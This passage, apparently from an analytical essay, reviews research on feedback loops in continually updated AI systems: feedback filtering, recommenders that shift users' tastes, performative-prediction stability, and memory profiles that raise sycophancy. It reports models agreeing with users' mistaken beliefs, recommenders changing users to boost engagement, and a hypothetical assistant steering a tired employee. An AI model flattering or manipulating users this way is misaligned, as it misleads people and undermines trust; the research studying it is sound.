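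### Learning from only part of the feedback

Some researchers want to extend this kind of learning to language models in general. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a cycle in which the company continually updates the model on its servers using experience gathered on the user's side, without paid annotators. The paper assumes that wider deployment brings a richer signal, but much of that signal is unusable, at least as a guide to how a model should behave by default.

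Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message of feedback into separate points and sort them by their relation to the original request:

- A Fix is something that every valid answer to the request must satisfy, such as getting a fact right or respecting a length limit.
- A Spec describes some valid answers but not others. A user who asks for a kitchen analogy has a preference that the next person may not share.
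- A Null gives no reliable direction for that request. A sudden demand for an unrelated poem is one example.

In a sample of real conversations, fewer than a fifth of the points were Fixes, about 43% were Specs and about 38% were Nulls. A system that learned from every message the same way would change its default behaviour for everyone largely in response to individual preferences and changes of subject.

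The method, called SLIFT, keeps the original model frozen and trains two small sets of additional weights. The first learns only from Fixes. It learns to answer without the correction in the way the original model would have answered with the correction in front of it. Its training minimises

D(new ‖ original shown the Fixes) + λ · D(new ‖ original).

The second term penalizes distance from the original model. Because that model stays frozen, the penalty doesn't reset as it does when each release becomes the next reference model. The second set of weights learns from Specs. It takes the request and the first answer as input, then either keeps the answer unchanged or proposes a change.

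Training a 14-billion-parameter open model on real feedback with SLIFT raised its score on an instruction-following test from 65.9% to 69.7%. Sending Fixes and Specs down the same path lowered that to 67.6%. Removing the examples in which the right decision was to leave the answer alone lowered it to 57.6%, well below the original model's score. People mostly write in when they want something changed, so a system trained only on their requests may learn to change things that were already right.

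Li and colleagues also found that feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on appeared in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks with real ones. The gap barely narrowed when they compared similar kinds of task. Results from simulated users may therefore make live learning look easier than it is.

SLIFT limits which feedback can change the default, and it could work with any release schedule. It might also filter out some pressure to flatter, since most requests don't require the model to agree with the user. But the frozen model sorts the feedback, so when a user confidently "corrects" a true statement, the protection works only if that model identifies the correction as wrong. SLIFT also can't sort a thumbs-up, which contains no separate points. The researchers tested repeated updating for only two rounds, with simulated users.

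### Advice and companionship

Chat companies also get fast feedback. Meta can see within ten minutes whether someone has continued a conversation. But when a chatbot advises someone to leave their husband, their reaction ten minutes later reflects how the advice felt. Users have often run a program within an hour of Composer editing it, so their reactions give some information about whether the code works.

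Programmers also usually want their code to work, and they have to deal with the problems if it doesn't. Dong and colleagues rely on this when they treat a programmer's final version as correct, and they say creative and subjective work has no equivalent. For that kind of work, a system would have to learn from users' satisfaction, the signal that went wrong in GPT-4o.

Regressions are also harder to measure in conversation. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which of two replies was more engaging. A reward model trained on such judgements matched a single annotator's choices about 59–60% of the time, hardly better than an untrained model. Training produced a clear improvement, from 67% to 71%, only on pairs where all three annotators agreed. If an improvement shows up only when the judges are unanimous, a small deterioration between two releases will be very hard to detect.

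Meta did correct faults that it could count. Emoji use rose sharply around the eleventh and twelfth versions, and the team brought it down over the next three by changing its guidelines and data. But a growing dependence on the chatbot would have raised the number of people who came back, which the team would have recorded as progress.

Coding products and chat products overlap. Programmers ask Composer whether a design is sound, and no test suite checks whether the reply was too kind. Because each update adjusts all the weights, Cursor can't improve the model's code every five hours without also changing its advice, so it would have to test the advice at every release too.

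## Feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems are updated from user data faster than most coding or chat models, but faster updates don't remove a flaw in that data. A music service learns only from the songs it plays. If it plays one song to 900 people and another to 100, and a fifth of listeners like each, it records 180 likes for the first song and 20 for the second. Dividing likes by plays corrects for this difference. But if the service tries such a song on only ten people, there is an 11% chance that none of them likes it. If the service then drops the song, it will never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

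Recommendations can also change listeners' tastes. Someone who hears a lot of jazz because a music service keeps playing it may come to like jazz, and the next training set will then include a real preference that the service helped create. Researchers have studied these loops mostly in simulations, because nobody can observe what a particular user would have liked without the recommender.

### Retraining on users with fixed tastes

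*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items arrived and every user chose one they hadn't tried before. Users had a good idea of what they would enjoy, but the order in which items were listed also influenced them. They chose the second item over the first only if it appealed to them at least 1.7 times as much.

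The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one based on everyone's actual tastes. They paired each user with the user the system rated most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two people who have each watched ten films, five of them the same, score 5/15, or a third. Good recommendations also lead similar people to similar items, so the researchers measured how far each score exceeded the ideal recommender's.

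Recommender systems trained only once made users slightly too similar, but the effect faded. In systems retrained at every step, the excess similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to become the most similar to others.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of frequent retraining, because the two sets of runs also differed in their data. The systems that were trained only once used 50 steps of choices made before any recommender was running. The retrained systems started after only ten such steps, so most of their data came from users who were already seeing their recommendations. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues kept retraining at every step but reweighted the data to counter the influence of earlier recommendations. Users became less similar to one another and enjoyed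 their choices more. Correcting the data may therefore matter more than retraining less often.

### When recommendations change tastes

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose tastes change. The user has a numerical level of interest in each item, which determines the chance of a click. An interest of 0 means a 50% chance, and an interest of 1 means 73%. For about half the items, the user's interest rises slightly with each click and falls each time the user ignores the item.

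Jiang and colleagues tested recommenders that showed five of 100 items at a time. All except a random one quickly narrowed their choices to five items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed to the same five. The researchers also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, showing someone the same item forever drives their interest in it to an extreme. The proof doesn't require the recommender to learn, so even a frozen system can greatly change its users' interests, and limiting how fast the model changes would not prevent this.

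More accurate recommenders narrowed the user's interests faster. Recommenders can also explore, which means showing items partly to learn how people respond to them. Exploring by adding a lot of random noise to an accurate recommender's rankings slowed the narrowing, but adding a little sped it up, because it helped the system discover the items that users would become most attached to.

A steady supply of new items was the best remedy, provided the recommender recommended them. An algorithm that shows every new item before returning to old favourites kept users' interests from running away even when the catalogue's growth was slowing. An algorithm that explores less did so only when the catalogue grew steadily. Recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user never explored, and interests ran away however fast the catalogue grew.

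All this depends on assuming that interest feeds on itself. In a simpler version of the model,

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b,

where k measures how strongly interest affects its own growth and b is a constant push. If k is positive, interest runs away. If k is between −2 and 0, interest returns to a fixed level, as it might for a song that people tire of. Interests are hidden, so k is hard to measure in real users, and it probably differs a great deal between a pop song and a conspiracy theory.

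### Systems that gain from changing their users

A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes. A system that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to change its users, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this protection can easily fail.

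The researchers first used a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. A selfish move gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so a learner that is always selfish averages −0.5 points a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Training on immediate reward alone should produce selfishness, and ordinary training did. The researchers then trained several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners cooperated, even though each still trained only on immediate reward, because those that happened to cooperate scored better and were more likely to be copied. Cooperation was more common with more learners and more frequent replacement.

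Cooperation is harmless in the game, but the equivalent in a simulated news service was changing the readers. Whenever the service put a topic at the top of the page, readers became more interested in it, and readers who saw little that interested them used the service less. Adding selection between recommenders made them accurate sooner, but readers' interests also shifted sooner and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so the evidence is the extra shift caused by selection, which appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

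Many companies already select between versions this way. A team that A/B tests several recommenders and keeps the one with the best user retention favors recommenders that change users in ways that bring them back, even if each was trained only to predict the next click. OpenAI similarly picked a version of GPT-4o that brought more people back each day. A one-week test leaves little time for users' tastes to change, but a company may run such tests for years.

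Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it wouldn't benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed measuring how a recommender changes its users' preferences and penalising those changes. They first trained a model on past choices to estimate each user's current preferences and predict the next choice. This let them simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender before releasing it. They then asked whether the items users chose would also have appealed to them if the recommender had not influenced their tastes. They approximated those uninfluenced tastes in two ways, using the user's original tastes and the tastes the user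 would have developed under random recommendations.

The penalised recommender earned its reward from engagement and from how well its items suited both stand-ins, all with equal weight. In a simulation where certain tastes made users more predictable and more engaged, the scores were:

| Recommender trained for | Engagement | Value under original tastes | Value under tastes after random recommendations |
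|---|---|---|---|
| The next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users towards tastes that were profitable to serve, and they ended up watching things their earlier selves would have got nothing from. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though few companies would accept it voluntarily. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of the simulated users themselves. They haven't shown that such a model would be accurate for real people, whose preferences depend on much more than the content they see.

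Deciding which changes are unwanted is also difficult. In Jiang's simulation, even random recommendations pushed tastes to extremes, only more slowly, so the baseline can drift too. Someone who discovers opera through a recommender may be delighted, but the penalty would still apply to the change. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

### When retraining settles down

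Whether a feedback loop runs away or settles depends on how strongly people react to the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition for settling in systems whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. Its example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to someone it expects to default, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's weights and D(θ) for the data that results once people respond to that model. Retraining chooses the weights with the lowest average loss, or error score, on this data:

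θ_next = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′), with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is one data point and ℓ is the loss. The model is stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives back the same weights. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the strength of people's reaction. Moving the weights by one unit shifts the data by at most ε units. The shift is the smallest average distance by which the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
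- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best weights, so the data pin those weights down firmly.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the weights move by one unit. (It has nothing to do with the training strength β used earlier for language models.)

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever that number is below 1.

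Suppose a video service predicts how many minutes a day someone will watch, and promotes its videos more heavily to people it expects to watch more. Without promotion the person would watch for 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds ε minutes of viewing. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β both equal 1. The service first predicts 10 minutes, then uses the latest observed watch time as its next prediction. With ε = 0.5, the person watches for 15 minutes, then 17.5, then 18.75, and the prediction settles at 20. With ε = 1.2, the person watches for 22 minutes, then 36, then 54, and watch time keeps rising until the person is watching all day.

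At 20 minutes, the prediction is perfect and the person watches twice as much as they would have without the service. Stability means only that retraining no longer changes the model, so a stable model can even be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases that meet the condition but in which the only stable model has the highest error of any available model, when each model's error is measured after people have reacted to it.

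Modern recommenders generally don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because γ requires the loss to curve upwards everywhere and a neural network's loss usually doesn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of the assumptions fails. Work since the original theorem has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that people react to the model's predictions and not directly to its weights, which is more realistic because users never see the weights. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the first positive results on finding stable models for some common losses that lack the required curvature.

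The condition is also easier to meet when the model influences only part of the data. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the factor falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ, where α measures how much of the data the model doesn't influence. If half the video service's data came from people who never saw its promotions, the runaway case with ε = 1.2 would have a factor of 0.6, and the prediction would settle at 25 minutes.

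A real system that fails the condition may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose loan applicants could adjust three of the ten facts it considered, such as how many credit lines they had open. They retrained the bank's model in small steps, for which the theory sets a stricter condition. The model settled when applicants reacted weakly but not when they reacted strongly, even though none of the reaction strengths tested met the stricter condition.

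### Smaller updates and longer waits

If a loop doesn't settle, the obvious remedy is to make each update smaller. Suppose the current model differs from the stable one by x, and full retraining on people's responses would produce a model that differs by a·x. If the company applies only a fraction η of the change, the new difference is

(1 − η)·x + η·a·x = [1 − η(1 − a)]·x.

When a is negative, retraining overshoots. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an app that forecasts travel times. If it predicts a quick trip, more drivers take the route and the trip becomes slower. Suppose a is −1.5, so each retraining multiplies the error by −1.5, and the forecast starts 10 minutes too low. The route fills with drivers, and the retrained forecast is 15 minutes too high. Drivers then avoid the route, and the next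 forecast is 22.5 minutes too low. If the company applies only half of each change, the error is multiplied by −0.25 instead, and the forecast goes from 10 minutes too low to 2.5 too high and then 0.6 too low. The forecast would settle if the company applied any fraction of each change below 0.8.

When a is greater than 1, the loop reinforces itself, as when a recommender overestimates someone's interest in a topic, shows more of it and makes the interest grow even more. With a = 1.5 and full updates, the difference doubles in about two rounds. Applying only a fraction η of each change slows the growth but doesn't stop it for any positive η. With η = 0.1, the difference is multiplied by 1.05 per round and doubles in about 14 rounds, which is two weeks for a system updated daily but less than two and a half hours for one updated every ten minutes.

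Updating more often can cancel the delay gained by making each update smaller. If the company applies a tenth of each change but updates ten times as often, and users respond just as quickly each time, the difference grows by a factor of 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63, in the time one full update would have multiplied it by 1.5. More generally, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that once reactions pass the threshold γ/β, gradual retraining diverges for some problems whatever the step size.

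Holding the model close to a fixed version can stop a self-reinforcing loop. Suppose again that a = 1.5 and the model starts 1 unit from the stable point. If each release is halfway between the previous release and the retrained model, the distance from the stable point grows to 9.3 units after ten rounds and 87 after twenty. If each release is instead halfway between the original model and the retrained model, the distance reaches 1.94 units after ten rounds and never passes 2. The distance would still grow without limit if the original model had a third of the weight or less. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar idea when they add a penalty for large weights to the training objective, which raises γ and can make retraining settle. These results support a cumulative limit more than a step limit, at least where the loop reinforces itself.

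Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared releasing a new model after every data point with training on many data points before each release. Both methods converge under the same condition, ε < γ/β. In their experiments, frequent release did better when people reacted weakly to the model, and waiting did better when they reacted strongly. With strong reactions, each small update under frequent release changed the data in a way that undid much of the update's progress.

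Waiting also takes fewer releases to reach a given accuracy, so users have to adapt to a new model fewer times. Reducing the expected squared error a hundredfold takes about ten times as many releases with one waiting schedule, compared with a hundred times as many if every data point triggers a release. In the bank simulation, waiting worked much better even when reactions were far too strong for any guarantee to apply. A cadence limit could therefore improve some recommenders, contrary to what one would expect from Cursor's argument for fresh data. But waiting doesn't raise the threshold at which a feedback loop can run away.

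### What speed is worth to a recommender company

The commercial case for fast updates is strong, although shortening an already short interval adds little. In Liu and colleagues' advertising simulation at ByteDance, updating the model every half hour raised ranking accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points over a model that received no updates, and updating it every five hours achieved about two-thirds of that gain.

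A live test gave a much larger result. On each of seven days, the continuously trained version of an advertising model beat the version trained in batches by 14–18% on the same kind of accuracy measure. The live result may have been larger because live users could respond to the model, whereas the simulation used recorded clicks. The two tests also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess. Neither test measured whether users' tastes changed, and a rise in accuracy could come partly from users becoming easier to predict.

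Speed also matters less for some parts of a system than for others. Monolith, ByteDance's recommender, updates its entries for individual users and items far more often than the network they share, which changes slowly. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss from leaving that network a day out of date. A limit could follow the same division, allowing immediate updates for a new song or a user's latest interest and requiring slower, tested updates for the part that affects every user. This would keep much of the benefit of speed, but it wouldn't stop a feedback loop that runs through one user's entries.

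Newer systems have continued the move toward faster updates, including the Yandex music recommender, which updates every ten minutes. A company that slowed its updates alone would probably lose some accuracy relative to its competitors, which is a reason to apply any limit only to the parts of a system where fast updates do harm.

### Evidence from real platforms

The effects of real recommenders have been less uniform than the collapse in Jiang's simulation, and Jiang and colleagues describe the early field evidence as conflicting. A 2014 study of the film site MovieLens by Tien Nguyen and colleagues found that the films recommended to users and the films they rated became less varied over time, but this narrowing was smaller for users who followed the recommendations than for those who didn't. In 2015 Eytan Bakshy and colleagues found that Facebook users' own choices limited their exposure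 to opposing political views more than the site's algorithm did.

An experiment at Spotify gives clearer evidence on variety. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, David Holtz and colleagues (2020) randomly gave some users personalised podcast recommendations and others the podcasts most popular with their demographic group. Personalisation increased listening by about 29% and reduced the variety of podcasts each person played by about 12%, but variety across the whole group rose by about 6%. Users became less alike in what they played, which is the opposite of the homogenisation in Chaney's simulation. This is partly because the list of popular podcasts used for comparison already pushes everyone towards the same few programmes.

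The most direct audits of radicalisation use automated accounts. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave such accounts the viewing histories of real YouTube users, then had some continue with what the real user watched and others follow the recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the real users' choices did, especially for histories full of partisan videos. When an account switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting its partisan past after about 30 videos. In the terms of the damping example, the recommender's error shrank once the behaviour changed. But automated accounts have no opinions to change, so these audits show what YouTube offers but not how it affects people.

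Experiments on people have mostly found small effects or none. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't change significantly. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had temporarily altered its ranking around the election to reduce the amount of untrustworthy news, so the study didn't compare chronological feeds with the usual algorithm.

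Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the rabbit-hole theory more directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. Even heavy slanting had little effect on opinions about policy. Chaney and Stewart, who had run the earlier simulation of homogenisation, co-wrote the paper.

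Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms warmed their feelings towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more of these posts cooled their feelings by a similar amount. Changing a feed can therefore affect users' feelings within days. But the researchers chose the changes themselves, so the experiment doesn't establish that a recommender learning from clicks would make similar ones.

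In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. It didn't significantly change hostility between the parties or which party people said they supported.

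Together, these studies make it unlikely that recommenders radicalise most of their users within weeks or months. They are much weaker evidence about slow effects, because the longest study lasted three months, and about small groups, because an average can hide a large change in 2% of people. They also can't detect changes that affect everyone. If publishers write angrier headlines because a ranking algorithm favours them, people with chronological feeds see those headlines too.

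The X experiment also suggests that a company may not be able to reverse the effects of a change by undoing it. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move their opinions back. They had started following conservative activists while using the ranked feed, and they kept following them after the switch. Restoring an older checkpoint would likewise leave those follows in place, and the older model would then learn from those accounts' posts and their new followers' reactions.

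## Drift in assistants that remember one user

Restoring an older checkpoint does not change what an assistant remembers. If a chatbot has a year of notes about someone, those notes will shape its answers under the old weights as well as the new ones. Two people can use the same checkpoint on the same day and get noticeably different assistants, and the difference can keep growing between releases.

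### How an assistant changes while its weights stay fixed

A language model receives each question along with other text, called its context. The context can include the conversation so far, individual notes from old conversations and a profile, which is a short summary of the user.

Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer divide a memory system's work into three steps. First, a language model reads a conversation and extracts short statements, such as "the user is training for a marathon." When the user later asks a question, the system then searches for related statements. Finally, it inserts them into the context, usually with an instruction about how to use them.

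Some assistants manage this memory themselves. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes systems in which the model decides what to keep, delegate or discard while its weights stay frozen. A coding agent might keep a file of working instructions and edit it after each task. If one irritated reply leads it to add an instruction to skip warnings, it will read that instruction before every later task, even after the user's irritation has passed.

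### Memory profiles and agreement

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from real users. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their usual queries, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as agreement sycophancy if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

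Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations as context, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
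| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised, though it can't have contained more information about the student. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the details. Two other results fit this explanation. Models that understood a student's personality better weren't significantly more sycophantic towards that student. And long synthetic conversations with no personal details increased sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The Llama figures deserve less weight, because that model wrote gibberish after many of the long contexts and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

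The study also covered perspective sycophancy, which means explaining a subject from the user's point of view. Students rated how closely explanations of US policy by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their politics. Giving the models the students' conversations made no significant difference on average. But explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model could describe the student's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing about them. Models apparently need to know something about users to adopt their perspective, though they can excuse users' behaviour without that knowledge.

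The study compared assistants with and without memory. It did not measure whether sycophancy was higher in the second week than in the first, so it cannot show whether the effect keeps growing as a profile gets longer.

### Results on newer models

A larger test from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It used 3,298 invented messages in which a synthetic user makes a doubtful claim, and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should have objected. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised that rate by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

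Someone else's profile made little difference, which seems to conflict with the idea that an instruction to personalise causes most of the effect. But the researchers had written each message for a particular synthetic person, so the matching profile usually had some bearing on the claim. Real profiles are often irrelevant to the question, as when a note about marathon training accompanies a question about tax. The average effect in ordinary use may therefore be well below 7 points and concentrated in the subjects that a person talks about most.

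The profile also had less effect when it was further from the message. It added 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding conversation separated the two. The technical conversation by itself slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, unlike the synthetic conversations in the earlier study.

Effects are much larger when a memory system has to select what to store. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They passed each conversation through one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, and then asked a related question with a known answer. They measured how often a model switched to the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

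GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the whole conversation in its context, and on 41.2% when it had notes from Mem0 instead. The notes averaged only 47 tokens. With them, its accuracy on questions with two options fell from 90% to 56%. On the science and medical questions, the switch rate rose far less, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The likely cause is that the systems took their notes mostly from the user's side of the conversation, which preserved the mistake and dropped the assistant's correction. When the researchers had the assistant argue against the mistake instead of supporting it, the switching rate on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0, but from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, whose notes seem to retain more of the assistant's side. When the user then admitted the error, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%. So an assistant can correct someone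 and still treat the mistaken belief as background months later, unless the person said they had changed their mind.

The wording that introduces the notes also contributed to sycophancy. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's turns in the memory or summarising the conversation as a whole, which suggests that ordinary engineering could solve much of this problem.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports mixed effects from giving nine models randomly chosen descriptions of a user. The models became more emotionally validating and hedged more. But when people asked for personal advice, the personalised answers were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, because the models used the person's traits to offer a different diagnosis. In debates, the models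 became more open to the user's position. Only one model was tested over ten rounds of argument, and it abandoned its position significantly more often when the other side drew on personal experience.

Another language model judged these answers, and the random descriptions had no particular connection to the questions. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat all personalisation as flattery, since an assistant that knows a user well can be blunter with them, as a doctor can with a familiar patient.

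### Training a separate model for each user

Engram, which launched in 2026, wants to put memory into a model's weights. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin describe training adapters, small sets of additional weights that modify a larger model. Engram currently trains them for teams that share a workspace, using each team's documents and conversations with AI agents. Biderman says teams are easier to start with because they have collected more material. He also says every person's computer and phone will one day be a useful target. Lin imagines a world in which everyone has their own model.

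Their commercial argument is that models waste a lot of computation rereading the same files. Biderman says a model trained on a company's documents can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000. They also argue that a model that has learned its surroundings can make connections nobody thought to search for.

Drift is harder to limit with adapters than with notes. Nobody can read an adapter to find out what it has learned about them, and the only reliable way to undo one lesson is to delete the whole adapter. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026), a paper unconnected with the company, also warns that storing someone's facts in the usual kind of adapter affects how the model handles unrelated text. The founders say the question of what belongs in the weights is unsolved.

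### Whether people notice the change

If users could easily tell when an assistant was becoming more agreeable, they could correct it themselves. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a similar ability in 246 people. Participants read a chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show six traits, including empathy and sycophancy. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated how strongly it had shown those traits. The study compared these ratings with scores calculated from the model's internal activity.

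Everyone first did this without help. Their ratings after the conversation were further from the model's scores than their predictions had been. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.64 with an ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.69 with a chatbot that would play characters.

In a second session, one group again had no help, another saw a fixed chart of the scores from before the conversation, and a third saw a chart that updated after every message and highlighted the largest change. Both charts made people's ratings modestly more accurate, and the updating chart helped more. By the end of the study, people who never saw a chart had become more confident that they could predict the chatbot, but no better at predicting it.

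The study's weak point is its use of the chatbot's internal scores as the standard for judging participants' ratings. One participant asked for advice about making friends and described the chatbot as very kind and empathetic, while its internal empathy score was negative throughout. The researchers count this as the participant's error, but the measure could equally be wrong. The sycophancy score is particularly doubtful, because messages designed to make the ordinary assistant more sycophantic moved that score by only 0.06, compared with 0.66 in the equivalent test of empathy. The charts also displayed the same scores that the researchers used to mark the ratings, which made some improvement likely.

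*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) proposes a way an assistant could change slowly over a long interaction. The assistant guesses what the user really wants, and its guess remains in the context and influences the next one. Its replies gradually depend more on its earlier guesses and less on the latest message, while the user finds it more and more understanding. In Yao's example, a tired employee repeatedly refuses to finish a report. The assistant treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to finish it, and the employee eventually gives in and trusts the assistant more afterwards.

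Yao illustrates this hypothesis with an invented conversation and assumes that assistants choose replies to keep people talking. The hypothesis is testable because it predicts that a plain refusal will change an assistant's behaviour less after six months of shared history than on the first day.

### Why release controls fit badly

A company can't test an assistant's memory of one user in advance, as it can test a checkpoint that millions of people will use, because the combination of model and memory doesn't exist until that user has created it. If a company trained a separate adapter for each of a million users and updated them hourly, it would produce 24 million new versions a day.

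A/B tests don't solve this either. Giving memory to half of all users would show its average effect, but not its effect on any one user, who has no comparison group. The average could also hide the effect on the few vulnerable users whom a model trained on ratings can learn to identify from the notes in its memory.

The user may also have asked for the change. If someone tells an assistant to stop questioning their business plan and it remembers, it is doing what they wanted. Most users have no such say when a new checkpoint makes an assistant flatter everyone.

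Release tests are still useful here. The same profile can have almost no effect on one model and a large effect on another, so a new checkpoint can change how everyone's existing notes affect the assistant's behavior. A company should test each checkpoint with a varied set of profiles attached, including long ones. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds a useful test of whether an assistant will confirm a plausible memory that isn't in its records.

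### Limits that could apply to memory

A delay before a memory takes effect would give people time to change their minds. Sycophancy fell sharply after a user admitted a mistake, which suggests that a system should at least wait until the conversation ends before recording a belief. The delay would suit opinions better than health facts, because a system has to take something like an allergy into account immediately.

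Expiry dates would suit information that becomes outdated. Biderman contrasts the number of a hotel room from a year ago, which nobody needs to remember, with the password to one's current home. Expiry is less useful against a belief that the user keeps repeating, because each repetition would create a new note. The assistant could even prompt the repetition by continuing to bring the belief up.

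**A cap on what a profile may alter** addresses the problem most directly. A company could let memory change the tone, format and choice of examples, but not which claims the assistant treats as true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. But someone has to recognise those tasks, and personal facts sometimes change the right answer, as when a medicine is safe for most people but not for someone with kidney disease. A blanket ban would also lose the benefit of accurate memories. When the simulated users held correct beliefs, memory systems led models to correct 72–87% of their wrong answers to moral questions and about 40% of those to science questions.

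Lin's more modest suggestion is to keep memories from different parts of life separate. She doesn't want a chatbot to base its bedsheet recommendations on the fact that she trained a model last week.

Jain and colleagues favour **visible and editable memory**. They propose pinning the profile to the top of the chat, showing which details influenced each answer and letting users turn personalisation down. This would help users correct notes that are wrong about them. It would help less with notes that accurately record a mistaken belief, because users who hold the belief will see nothing to correct. It also wouldn't work for an adapter.

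**A reset** deletes the notes or the adapter and restores the common version. It is the simplest control but the most disruptive for the user, who loses the useful memories too. It also depends on the user suspecting a problem.

**Periodic comparison with the memory-free model** can reveal drift even when nobody suspects it. The company asks the same model the same question twice, once with its memory of the user and once without. Recommender researchers lack this comparison, but here it requires only a second answer. The memory-free model is also a fixed reference for measuring drift, at least until the company changes the weights.

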